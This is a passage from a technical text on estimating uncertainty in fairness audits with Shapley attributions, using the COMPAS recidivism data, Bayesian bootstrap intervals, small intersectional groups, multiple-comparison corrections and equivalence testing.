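To estimate the uncertainty, Mase and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random weights with the Bayesian bootstrap. They recomputed the cohort Shapley values for each set, because reweighting the defendants changes the cohort means. This captures more uncertainty than keeping each person's attributions fixed and reweighting only the group averages.

They report that the race attribution for the residual is significantly negative for Black defendants and significantly positive for white defendants, among both men and women. Averaged over all men or all women, it is close to zero because the effects for the two races nearly cancel. They plot the draws but give no numerical limits.

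The published counts are enough to compute an interval for the *total* gap in average residuals, which is 0.113. The variance formula for the Bayesian bootstrap gives this gap a standard deviation of 0.016 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.081 to 0.145. With thousands of defendants in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the total gap. This interval does not measure the uncertainty in the part of the gap attributable to race.

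The researchers also plotted the draws for one Black defendant, whose race attribution for the residual was the most negative. As expected, these draws are more spread out than those for the group averages. The researchers acknowledge that picking an extreme case after seeing the data adds a further problem.

### The cut-off and the outcome records

Some of the conclusions depend on choices that the intervals don't account for, such as the cut-off. A COMPAS score of 5 is a decile in a ranking, so treating it as a prediction that someone will reoffend is the researchers' convention. If the cut-off were 6, COMPAS would flag 47% of Black and 24% of white defendants. The average residual would be +0.049 for Black and +0.155 for white defendants, so both groups would reoffend more often than "predicted". The gap between the groups would shrink only slightly, from 0.113 to 0.106.

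The outcome records have an error too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing mistake had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's two-year file. Correcting it removes about 31% of the reoffenders and lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. If the same share is removed from both groups and the error rates don't change, the average residual would fall to about −0.118 for Black defendants and almost exactly zero for white defendants, a gap of 0.118.

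The claim that white defendants reoffend more often than predicted is therefore risky to repeat. The difference between the groups is the safer finding, because it stays at about 11 or 12 points under either change.

### Whether an unused feature deserves credit

Kumar and colleagues describe two positions on whether to credit a feature the model doesn't use. Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the model's output. Their position suits someone who wants to change a decision, since a rejected applicant can't act on being told that race contributed to the result. Adler and colleagues argue that a model can use the information in a feature without using the feature itself, whenever other inputs help predict it. This position suits an auditor looking for redlining.

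According to Kumar and colleagues, both choices have problems. Marginal methods depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, and conditional methods depend on which features the auditor includes. They demonstrate the second problem by adding an exact copy of a feature, which changes the attributions even though the copy adds no information.

To put numbers on it, suppose an audit includes prior arrests and race. Revealing prior arrests first moves a defendant's average predicted risk by 10 points, revealing race first moves it by 12, and revealing both moves it by 16. A second auditor adds neighbourhood, which in this town matches race perfectly:

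| Feature | Without neighbourhood | With neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | 7 | 6 |
| Race | 9 | 5 |
| Neighbourhood | – | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

Race drops from the largest attribution to one of the smallest, even though the predictions and the people are the same. Adding the attributions for race and neighbourhood doesn't recover the original 9. A vendor who wanted race to look unimportant could propose a long list of features correlated with it. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features can make a protected attribute look less important than it is.

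Giving duplicate inputs equal credit does have an advantage. A trained model may rely on one of two nearly identical inputs and ignore the other more or less by accident, and marginal attributions would reflect that accident. Cohort Shapley gives both inputs the same attribution if the auditor defines similarity the same way for each.

Frye and colleagues propose using causal knowledge to settle such cases, by counting only orders in which causes come before their effects. If race must come before neighbourhood in the example, neighbourhood gets nothing, race gets 10 points and prior arrests get 6. Kumar and colleagues object that the result then depends heavily on how much causal knowledge the auditor uses. An auditor can at least fix the list of features in advance and report the race attribution with and without its closest proxies.

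### Age, criminal history and missing variables

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) present the strongest challenge to a racial reading of the results in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They plotted COMPAS scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history or other risk factors. These scores followed a bent line, although Northpointe's documentation describes a formula that is linear in age. ProPublica assumed a straight line when it adjusted for age in a regression, so its estimate for race could have included part of the effect of age.

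Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their bent line from the scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.572 to 0.562 in a linear model and from 0.533 to 0.524 in a random forest. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

Prediction error is an insensitive test of this. If race is coded as two groups of equal size, the improvement in the linear model corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 in the raw score between otherwise similar people. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, being four years younger has roughly the same effect for a defendant under 33. A difference that size may be modest for predicting one person's score but still matter when it applies to a whole group.

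The reconstruction also led to a dispute over Northpointe's formula. Jackson and Mendoza objected to treating the published equation as an exact description. In their reply, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin and colleagues asked whether the real formula might first transform age in some undisclosed way, which outsiders cannot determine without access to the formula.

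Age alone can produce the pattern of errors that ProPublica found. The median age in the data was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts another arrest only for people aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gaps for COMPAS are 20 and 21 points, so the rule reproduces about half of each. Rudin and colleagues add that earlier work found a simple model using age and prior offences to be as unequal as COMPAS.

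This matters for cohort Shapley because its middle age band runs from 25 to 45. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, a 26-year-old's raw score is about 0.74 higher than a 44-year-old's from age alone, yet the audit treats the two as the same age. If Black defendants are younger within the band, revealing race also reveals something about age, and the audit attributes part of age's effect to race. An auditor could test this by repeating the analysis with ten age bands. The race attribution would then be less confounded with age, but the cohort means would be noisier because there would be 400 profiles with about 13 defendants each.

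Finer bands can't make up for missing variables. The public data contain none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. Rudin and colleagues suspect that these items are highly correlated with race. If they are, part of the race attribution may reflect answers about jobs or schooling that COMPAS uses. Including those answers would change how the attributions divide the gap.

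For these reasons, Mase and colleagues decline to say whether COMPAS is fair. They warn that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects, and they leave the choice of variables and defendants to criminal justice experts. They also note that critics of ProPublica question whether pre-trial defendants are the right people to study, arguing that COMPAS was designed for a different stage of the legal process.

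## Small groups and many comparisons

The COMPAS data cover thousands of Black and white defendants, and in groups of that size the Bayesian bootstrap gives almost the same interval for an average as a textbook formula. In a group of six, its interval is far too narrow, so the method is least reliable for the underrepresented groups that most need a fairness check.

### How much too narrow

For an average, the Bayesian bootstrap's standard deviation is √((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)) times the textbook standard error, or 0.845 times for six people. The textbook interval also allows for the fact that six people give only a rough idea of how spread out the attributions are. It multiplies the standard error by a value from the *t* distribution, 2.57 for six people, where the Bayesian bootstrap in effect uses 1.96. Together, the two differences make the Bayesian bootstrap interval only 64% as wide:

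$$0.845 \times \frac{1.96}{2.57} \approx 0.64$$

The six people in the earlier example had late-payment attributions averaging 0.070. The Bayesian bootstrap interval for this average is about 0.045 to 0.095, and the *t* interval is 0.031 to 0.109.

If attributions follow a normal distribution, it is possible to calculate how often a "95%" interval from the Bayesian bootstrap would contain the true average:

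| People in the group | Width compared with the *t* interval | Share of intervals containing the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 70% |
| 6 | 64% | 84% |
| 12 | 82% | 90% |
| 30 | 93% | 93% |
| 100 | 98% | 94% |

An auditor can correct for this by stretching the draws away from the group's plain average. For six people, the stretch factor is 1/0.64, or about 1.55. This reproduces the *t* interval when the attributions are roughly symmetrical. Unlike the original interval, the stretched one can extend past the group's smallest and largest attributions, but it can still be much too narrow if the sample missed a few extreme members.

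### Rates and groups with no events

Small groups are a bigger problem when the auditor compares rates, such as false positive rates. Suppose the lender wrongly flags *k* of the *n* repayers in a group. In each draw, the group's rate is the total weight of those *k* people, which has a Beta(*k*, *n* − *k*) distribution. If *k* is zero, the interval has no width, as with the 12 repayers earlier.

A common remedy is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before seeing the data. It has the effect of adding one imaginary flagged person and one imaginary unflagged person, so the posterior becomes Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1):

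| Flagged | Bayesian bootstrap, 95% interval | Uniform prior, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0% to 0% | 0.3% to 34% |
| 1 of 8 | 0.4% to 41% | 3% to 48% |
| 2 of 8 | 4% to 58% | 7% to 60% |

Zero-width intervals are common in small groups. If the true rate is 10%, 43% of samples of eight people (0.9⁸) contain no flagged person.

The price of a uniform prior is that it pulls small groups towards 50%. The average estimate after 0 of 8 is 10%, and after 0 of 2 it is 25%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* shows how much this matters for intersectional groups, which combine several protected attributes. It trained a model on the Adult data and compared how often the model predicted a high income inside and outside each group:

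| Group | People | Ordinary bootstrap | Uniform prior | Prior based on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 | −0.236 to 0.037 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 | −0.196 to 0.052 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.174 to −0.115 | −0.179 to −0.123 |
| All Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 | −0.138 to −0.113 |

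With two people in the group, the ordinary bootstrap is absurdly precise, placing the gap within about one percentage point. The uniform prior gives a suitably wide interval, but that interval excludes the observed gap of about −0.198 because the prior pulls the group's rate up from zero. With 210 people, the choice between the two methods hardly matters.

The prior in the last column uses the counts of high and low earners in the training data. It makes the interval for the two girls much narrower. But those counts reflect people's actual incomes, not the model's predictions, so the prior can carry a historical disparity into the estimate of the model's disparity.

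### A group of 42 students

*Fairness Theatre* shows how wide such intervals get in a realistic audit. Its test set had 42,138 students, including 42 of unknown gender. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 completed their programme and 24 did not. The researchers resampled the students 5,000 times to calculate the intervals.

The system correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18 successful students (67%, interval 43% to 88%). It also wrongly predicted success for 7 of the 24 unsuccessful ones (29%, interval 12% to 48%), so advisers would not contact these seven struggling students. The college can't tell whether the system misses one in eight struggling students in this group or almost half of them.

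The system recognised 93% of successful men and 97% of successful women, both above the upper end of the wide interval for the 42. The data suggest that the system serves this group worse, but the gap with men could be anywhere from about 5 to 50 percentage points.

One of the fairness corrections in the study predicted success for all 18 successful students. The bootstrap interval for that rate runs from 100% to 100%. A uniform prior gives about 82% to 100%, which better reflects the uncertainty in a sample of 18. *Fairness Theatre* urges caution with any group of fewer than 100.

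### Borrowing information

An auditor can widen an implausible interval or narrow an uninformative one by using information from people outside the small group. In the Bayesian bootstrap, this means adding values that nobody in the group had. *Beyond Objective Priors for the Bayesian Bootstrap Analysis of Survey Data* (Carota, 2009) describes the total weight on these values as the size of an imaginary sample.

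For example, the auditor could add the 400 people in group B to the six in group A, but give them a combined weight equivalent to two people. In the code, each of the 400 gets a random number from a gamma distribution with shape 2/400, and the six keep their exponential numbers. The expected average for group A becomes

$$\frac{6 \times 0.070 + 2 \times 0.010}{8} = 0.055$$

The standard deviation rises from 0.013 to 0.016, and the average can now exceed the largest attribution among the six people. But the estimated gap between the groups also falls from 0.060 to 0.045, only because the auditor assumed that group A might resemble group B.

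The shape of a prior matters as well as its weight. Aitkin found that adding unobserved incomes to the Bayesian bootstrap brought no improvement. Carota explains that Aitkin's prior was spread evenly over the observed range, although incomes cluster around a typical value. Giving this prior more weight distorted the analysis more.

A hierarchical model learns from the data how much to borrow. It assumes that the true averages of several groups vary around a common average *m* with standard deviation τ. If a group's own average is *y* with standard error *s*, the pooled estimate is

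$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(y - m)$$

Suppose *m* and τ are both 0.02. The six-person group has an average of 0.070 and a standard error of 0.0153, so the fraction is 0.63 and the pooled estimate is 0.052. In a group of 400 with a standard error of 0.0025, the fraction is 0.98 and the estimate barely changes. This adjustment, called shrinkage, reduces the error on average across many groups. But if the model treats the six-person group unusually badly, shrinkage will hide part of the difference. τ is also hard to estimate from only a handful of groups.

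Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, used a hierarchical model to deal with scarce outcome records. To show how unreliable simple estimates are, they first drew 1,000 samples of 50, 100 or 200 people with known outcomes from each of four datasets and calculated the gap in true positive rates. Many estimates were two or three times the true gap, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign.

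In a simulation, the smaller group made up 20% of the data, 20% of each group had the outcome, and the true positive rates were 95% and 90%. An auditor would need at least 96,000 outcome records to have a 95% chance of estimating the 5-point gap to within 1 point. Only about 3,800 of those records would belong to people in the smaller group who had the outcome, and the precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of these people.

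Ji and colleagues therefore also used people whose scores were available but whose outcomes were unknown. They used the people with known outcomes to fit a curve for each group that converts the model's score into a realistic probability. The curves' parameters come from a shared distribution, so data from the other groups help estimate the curve for a group with few outcome records. The converted scores then replace the missing outcomes. This consistently reduced the estimation error across datasets and models, even with very few outcome records. But the method depends on accurate curves. Ji and colleagues proved that the error in the expected gap is at most the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors, and adding more people without known outcomes would not reduce that sum.

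Attribution gaps in predictions don't need this technique, because they don't use outcomes. The auditor can simply include everyone whom the model can score.

Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, prefer confidence intervals to Bayesian models for intersectional groups. They accept that Bayesian estimates may be more accurate, but object that the models do not support the same statistical and ethical analysis. This objection has some basis, because a pooled interval can perform well on average across groups while regularly missing the true value in the most unusual one. An auditor who uses pooling should report the unpooled estimate beside the pooled one.

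### When a group is too small to judge

Sometimes no result from a small group could show a disparity. The auditor can find out before looking at the decisions. Suppose the lender approves 10% of applicants overall and rejects all *n* members of a small group. With a uniform prior, the group's approval rate has a Beta(1, *n* + 1) posterior, and the upper end of its 95% interval is below 10% only if

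$$0.9^{\,n+1} < 0.025$$

This requires at least 35 people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* reports the same figure and shows how the limit changes with the approval rate. If half of all applicants are approved, a group of ten can show a disadvantage only if the lender rejects at least nine of them. Ferrara calls the region below the limit a "no-power zone".

The test in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses a large-sample formula if the group and everyone else each have at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions. Otherwise it uses a uniform prior. The paper compares the test with a rule that flags any gap above 10 percentage points, using groups defined by combinations of race, age and sex in the Adult and COMPAS data, over 20 random splits into training and test sets. In one small COMPAS group, the 10-point rule found a violation in about half the splits,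 while the test never did. In a large Adult group, the test detected a gap that the rule missed.

The exact choice of 30 as the cut-off matters little. On the Adult data, the test found 1,097 violations across all groups and splits with a cut-off of 20, 30 or 40. With a cut-off of 1, which applies the large-sample formula almost everywhere, it found 1,159. The extra violations probably come from small groups with rates near 0% or 100%, where the formula greatly underestimates the uncertainty.

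*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns these intervals into a score called significant excess. A group scores zero if its interval includes zero, and otherwise its score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. With a uniform prior, the two girls in the Adult data score 0 and the 210 white women over 65 score 0.115. The paper also uses statistical evidence during training to avoid penalising the model heavily for gaps that could be noise. This balanced fairness and usefulness better than the comparison methods across sparse intersectional groups.

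The score is averaged over all groups, which is a weakness when it is used to measure a finished model. Dividing people more finely creates more groups that are too small to score above zero, so the average can fall even though the model hasn't changed.

For a group in the no-power zone, the verdict should be "cannot tell", along with the number of people needed to reach one. For example, if the lender has flagged nobody in a group, the group needs at least 71 people for the upper end of a uniform-prior interval to fall below 5%.

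### Sixty intervals at once

Four groups form six pairs, so comparing each pair on ten features gives 60 attribution gaps. If all the true gaps are zero and every 95% interval works as intended, about three of the 60 intervals will exclude zero by chance. If the 60 gaps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%.

Small groups increase the number of false alarms. If one of the four groups has six people, 30 of the 60 gaps involve it. With 84% coverage, about five of those 30 intervals would exclude zero by chance, and the total would be about six false alarms instead of three.

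The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. Each of the 60 intervals then becomes a 99.92% interval, about 1.7 times as wide. With 4,000 draws, fewer than two fall beyond each end, so the auditor needs many more draws or the normal approximation. The Bayesian bootstrap again works poorly for the six-person group. It would give an average of 0.07 ± 0.04, compared with 0.07 ± 0.11 from the *t* distribution, which has much heavier tails.

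Bonferroni's correction is wider than necessary when the gaps are related, as they are here. Pairs of groups share members, and all the features come from the same people. A joint interval takes this into account. In each draw, the auditor measures how far every gap is from its average, in units of its own standard deviation, and records the largest distance. The 95% quantile of these largest distances replaces 1.96 in all the intervals:

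```python
from itertools import combinations

means = {name: weighted_means(phi) for name, phi in groups.items()}
gaps = np.hstack([means[a] - means[b] for a, b in combinations(means, 2)])
centre, sd = gaps.mean(axis=0), gaps.std(axis=0)
c = np.quantile((np.abs(gaps - centre) / sd).max(axis=1), 0.95)
low, high = centre - c * sd, centre + c * sd
```

Here `groups` holds one table of attributions per group. The code draws each group's weights once and uses them in every pair, which preserves the correlations between the gaps. For 60 gaps, `c` will be between 1.96 (if the gaps are perfectly correlated) and about 3.3 (if they are independent). Any feature whose gap never varies needs to be left out because the gap's standard deviation is zero.

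An auditor screening many groups may accept a few false alarms to find more real problems. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/*m*. It then flags that result and all those before it. With 60 comparisons, the limit is 0.0008 for the smallest p-value and 0.0083 for the tenth smallest.

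Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, combine the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with p-values from the ordinary bootstrap. They prove that this works in large samples if the groups don't overlap or the metric is based on yes/no outcomes. Attribution gaps between pairs of groups meet neither condition, so joint intervals are safer for them. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses Benjamini–Hochberg to decide which groups to flag.

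*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which simulates audits of 26 groups among 1,000 people, points out that every flag is false when there are no real violations. In that case, a 5% limit means that 5% of audits flag at least one group, so it doesn't guarantee that 95% of the flags in any particular audit are correct.

### Searching for the worst subgroup

The largest gap in an audit is usually an overestimate, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has inflated. Suppose 1,000 people fall into 26 equal groups and the lender's true flag rate is 20% in every group. With about 38 people per group, each observed rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. On average, the highest observed rate will be about 13 points too high, and the gap between the highest and lowest will be about 25 points, even though the true gap is zero.

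*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found this upward bias in every summary measure of group disparity it tested, using 1,000 simulations per setting. An ordinary interval around the worst gap doesn't correct this bias, because the interval is centred on the inflated estimate. Joint intervals do better because they are designed to contain all the gaps at once, including whichever one the auditor later singles out.

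Joint intervals become impractical when the auditor searches through every combination of protected attributes. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) developed an algorithm for such searches, which looks for the subgroup in which a feature's average importance, measured by SHAP or another method, differs most from its average in the whole dataset. To check that the search hadn't inflated the differences, they measured them again on data it had not used, and the differences held up. In about half the cases, combinations of attributes gave larger differences on the new data than single attributes did.

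Any audit would do well to search for gaps in one part of the data and estimate them in the other, although this makes small groups even smaller. In COMPAS data, Chang and colleagues found that prior convictions mattered much more to a model's predictions in a subgroup consisting largely of Native American and African American men. But the model's accuracy was only about 1% lower for that subgroup, and its false positive rate about 1% higher. A difference in attributions that also appears in the second part of the data may therefore still accompany only a small difference in errors.

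### Showing that a gap is small

An interval that includes zero does not show that two groups are equal. The lender's interval for the difference in false positive rates, −2 to 35 percentage points, is compatible with no gap and with a gap of 35 points. The study of undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease assumed that a non-significant difference was evidence of fairness. Under that assumption, collecting less data would make a model more likely to pass an audit, because smaller samples generally give wider intervals.

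To show that a gap is small, the auditor must first set the limit below which a gap counts as small, called the equivalence margin. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as this margin, whereas a usual significance test starts by assuming that there is no gap. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that the standard equivalence test at the 5% level amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% error at each end. With Bayesian bootstrap draws, the auditor can check that fewer than 5% are below the negative margin and fewer than 5% are above the positive one.

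Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, build this into an audit with three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. The late-payment gap of 6 percentage points shows how the verdicts work if a gap fails when its whole interval is outside the margin. The Bayesian bootstrap gives a 90% interval of 3.8 to 8.2 points, and the *t* distribution gives 2.9 to 9.1:

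| Margin | Verdict from the Bayesian bootstrap | Verdict from the *t* interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Fail | Insufficient information |
| 5 points | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
| 9 points | Pass | Insufficient information |

Bayesian bootstrap intervals are too narrow for small groups, so they can lead an auditor to conclude that a disparity is above or below the margin when the data don't settle the question. The auditor should correct a small group's interval before comparing it with the margin. The auditor must also fix the margin before seeing the interval, since anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that produces the verdict they want.

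A margin also keeps an audit of a very large group from failing a model over a trivial gap. Huang and Hooker tested premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois for proxy discrimination, in which a rating factor stands in for race. Their corrected test found a statistically significant effect at all 34, but the effect exceeded the threshold at only 16.

If a model passes only when all 60 gaps are within the margin, the auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because each extra comparison makes passing harder. But small groups will usually prevent a pass. In a group of 42 with a rate near 45%, a 90% interval extends about 13 points either side of the estimate. With a margin of 10 points, the model could not pass even if the observed gap from a much larger group were zero. With a margin of 5 points, the small group would need about 270 people for the model to pass at a gap of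 zero.

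## Uncertainty that reweighting people does not capture

A Bayesian bootstrap interval treats each person's SHAP values as fixed, even after corrections for small groups and multiple comparisons. Those values could differ with another reference sample, other random numbers in the SHAP software or other training data. Whether the interval should include this variation depends on the auditor's question.

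| What could have been different | What to recompute | Cost | When to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people in the audit | The weighted averages | Seconds | The auditor wants to draw conclusions about future applicants |
| The reference data | Everyone's attributions | Up to one SHAP run per draw | The reference people are a sample from a larger population |
| The SHAP software's random numbers | Everyone's attributions | A few SHAP runs | The software approximates the Shapley formula |
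| The training data | The model and everyone's attributions | One training run and one SHAP run per draw | The auditor is judging how the lender builds models |

If a lender will keep using one finished model, refitting it would only add uncertainty about models that nobody uses. If the lender retrains every three months, or a regulator has to approve the training procedure, the attribution gap will vary between versions of the model, and the interval should include that variation.

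### Random error in the SHAP algorithm

Software that approximates SHAP often samples *M* random orders of the features and averages what a feature adds in each. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual 95% interval for the result:

$$\hat\phi \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the amounts the feature adds in different orders. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. With ten features and 100 reference people, each order requires about 1,100 predictions per person.

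Checking that the attributions add up to the correct total cannot reveal the error from sampling feature orders. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that sampled attributions have the correct sum with any number of orders, provided that all the features share the same orders.

Interactions between features determine how large the error is. In *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023), some estimates from 25 samples were far from the exact values. Features that didn't interact with others had no error, because they add the same amount in every order. With ten or fewer features, there are at most 1,024 sets of features, so the software can evaluate all of them.

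If the software samples new orders for each person, the errors largely average out within a group. For example, if *s* is 10 percentage points and *M* is 100, each person's attribution has a standard error of 1 point, but the average for six people has a standard error of only 0.4 points. The Bayesian bootstrap already includes this error, because the error makes the six attributions more spread out. If everyone shares the same orders, the error may not shrink as the group grows, and reweighting people won't reveal it. An auditor can check for this by running SHAP again with a different random seed and comparing the attribution gaps.

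### Sampling the reference data

Everyone in an audit normally shares the same reference data, so an unusual reference sample affects all the attributions at once. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explained the same models five times, each time with a different random sample of 100 reference people. For a neural network that predicted serious credit delinquency, two runs disagreed about a person's most important feature in 43% of comparisons. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found similar fluctuations in models of hospital data, and these fluctuations decreased as the reference sample grew.

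Attribution gaps are much more stable than these individual explanations. In the earlier model, a late payment adds 30 percentage points to the risk of default for someone with a long job history and 40 points for someone with a short one. Suppose that 50% of group A and 20% of group B have a late payment, and that half of each group has a short job history, whether or not they have a late payment. The auditor draws 100 reference people from a population in which the groups are equally large.

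An applicant with both features then has a late-payment attribution of about 24 points, with a standard error of 1.8 points from the reference sample. The attribution gap is 10.5 points, with a standard error of less than 0.1. If the reference sample contains too many late payments, the late-payment attributions in both groups fall by nearly the same amount, so the error nearly cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's average from the other's. The remaining error comes from the interaction between the two features, and a model without interactions would have none in the gap.

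The auditor could include the remaining error by repeatedly drawing a new reference sample and rerunning SHAP, but this can be very slow. Hwang and colleagues report that one run for 9,000 people, with 100 reference people, took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a thousand runs would take almost three years.

With marginal removal, there is a shortcut. An attribution is the average of the attributions the auditor would get by using each of the *K* reference people alone:

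$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_{ij}^{(k)}$$

The auditor can store these separate values and then reweight the reference people together with the people in the audit:

```python
def draw_gap():
    r = rng.exponential(1.0, pairs_A.shape[1])
    a = rng.exponential(1.0, pairs_A.shape[0])
    b = rng.exponential(1.0, pairs_B.shape[0])
    mean_A = np.einsum("i,k,ikj->j", a / a.sum(), r / r.sum(), pairs_A)
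    mean_B = np.einsum("i,k,ikj->j", b / b.sum(), r / r.sum(), pairs_B)
    return mean_A - mean_B
```

`pairs_A` and `pairs_B` hold one value for each combination of person, reference person and feature. Both groups use the same reference weights, `r`, so the shared errors still cancel. The shortcut doesn't work for conditional removal, where the matching reference people depend on which features are present.

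### Refitting the model

To judge a training procedure, the auditor resamples or reweights the training data for each draw, retrains the model with the same tuning steps, recomputes the SHAP values and then reweights the people in the audit. If training takes ten minutes and computing SHAP values takes five, 200 draws take 50 hours. The auditor also needs the training data, which a vendor may not share.

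Suppose the late-payment gap in the earlier example, 0.060, varies between refitted models with a standard deviation of 0.010. Reweighting people gave a standard deviation of 0.0131. Combining the two gives √(0.0131² + 0.010²) = 0.0165, and the 95% interval widens from 0.034–0.086 to 0.028–0.092.

Refitting tends to matter more with small datasets. Hwang and colleagues also retrained their models with different random seeds. On datasets of 392 and 988 people, retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new reference sample did. On two datasets of about 45,000 people, the reference sample mattered more. Because the training data stayed the same, a full refit could produce more variation than they found.

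*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* separates the sources of variation in a model's prediction *ŷ*. Writing *D* for the data, *M* for the chosen type of model and θ for its parameters, the variance splits into four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) ={}& \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid M,\theta,D)] + \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[\hat y \mid M,\theta,D] \mid M,D)] \\ &+ \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[\hat y \mid M,D] \mid D)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[\hat y \mid D])\end{aligned}$$

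The four terms are, in order, the randomness that would remain even if the parameters were known, uncertainty about the parameters, uncertainty about which model to choose, and variation between datasets. The same split applies to a measure of unfairness. The study estimates the parameter and dataset terms.

Its models are linear and logistic regressions that include protected attributes but limit their influence. For linear regression, unfairness is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that comes from the protected attributes. The modeller sets a target for this share, such as 0.1, and a penalty keeps the fitted model at the target.

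The study's bootstrap procedure resamples the whole dataset and splits the result into training and validation sets. It then resamples the training set repeatedly, fits a model each time, and measures unfairness and accuracy on the validation set. Because the first resampling comes before the split, copies of the same person's record can land in both sets, which can slightly inflate the measured accuracy. The Bayesian procedure fits the model once, draws 200 sets of coefficients from the posterior, and calculates unfairness for each.

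In simulations with 50 to 500 people, the researchers tested three kinds of bootstrap interval for the coefficients of the protected attributes. The double bootstrap resamples each resample to correct for bias, and the residual bootstrap resamples prediction errors instead of people.

| Method | Linear regression: intervals containing the target value | Linear regression: length | Logistic regression: intervals containing the target value |
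|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 89–94% | About right | 94–96% |
| Double bootstrap | Up to 97% | About 60% too long | 90–93% |
| Residual bootstrap | 100% | About 20 times too long | Not applicable |

No method was best for both kinds of regression, so an auditor who refits a model should first test the chosen interval on simulated data.

In the Bayesian simulations, the posterior probability that a model was less fair than its target was over 50%, and in some draws its unfairness was 50% above the target. This happens because the unfairness measure curves upwards, so errors in the coefficients raise it more than they lower it.

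The researchers then analysed the college grades of 20,800 US law students and rearrest among 5,855 defendants in the COMPAS data, with race, sex and age as the protected attributes. The intervals were narrow enough to distinguish models with neighbouring targets in the student data, but in the COMPAS data even models with targets of 0.2 and 0.5 had overlapping intervals. They conclude that a modeller who must stay below a legal limit needs to aim below it by a margin that depends on the data.

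The paper recommends the bootstrap to a regulator who asks whether a procedure usually produces compliant models, and the Bayesian analysis to an analyst who asks whether a particular model complies. The Bayesian analysis doesn't suit an audit of a deployed model, because the model's coefficients are known and fixed, while the posterior describes coefficients it might have had. The auditor should keep the model as it is and reweight only the people.

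*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for tree models that takes less computation because it avoids refitting. The method adds a few imaginary people with unknown outcomes to the leaves, the endpoints where a tree stores its predictions. If 20 of the 60 people in a leaf defaulted, adding one person turns the predicted risk of 33.3% into a range from 20/61 (32.8%) to 21/61 (34.4%). SHAP values are weighted sums of leaf predictions, so the ranges for the leaves give a range for each SHAP value. These ranges show which SHAP values are fragile, but the method keeps the tree's splits fixed, whereas retraining can change them.

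### Why absolute averages are harder

For a fixed model with exact attributions, the Bayesian bootstrap works equally well for signed and absolute averages, because each person contributes one known number. The absolute average is harder to estimate when the attributions contain errors, either because of sampling or because the auditor wants to learn about something beyond the fitted model.

In a signed average, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. The absolute value turns both into positive numbers. If a feature's true attribution is zero for everyone and the estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average absolute attribution is

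$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Adding more people doesn't reduce this bias. It only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

The bias can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose a feature has no effect in either group, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in a large group and 4 points in a small one. The absolute averages would be about 0.8 and 3.2 points.

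The absolute value function also causes a problem because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, while the usual formulas for standard errors assume that a small error has a roughly proportional effect. Many attributions may lie at or near zero, because a feature often has little effect on some people.

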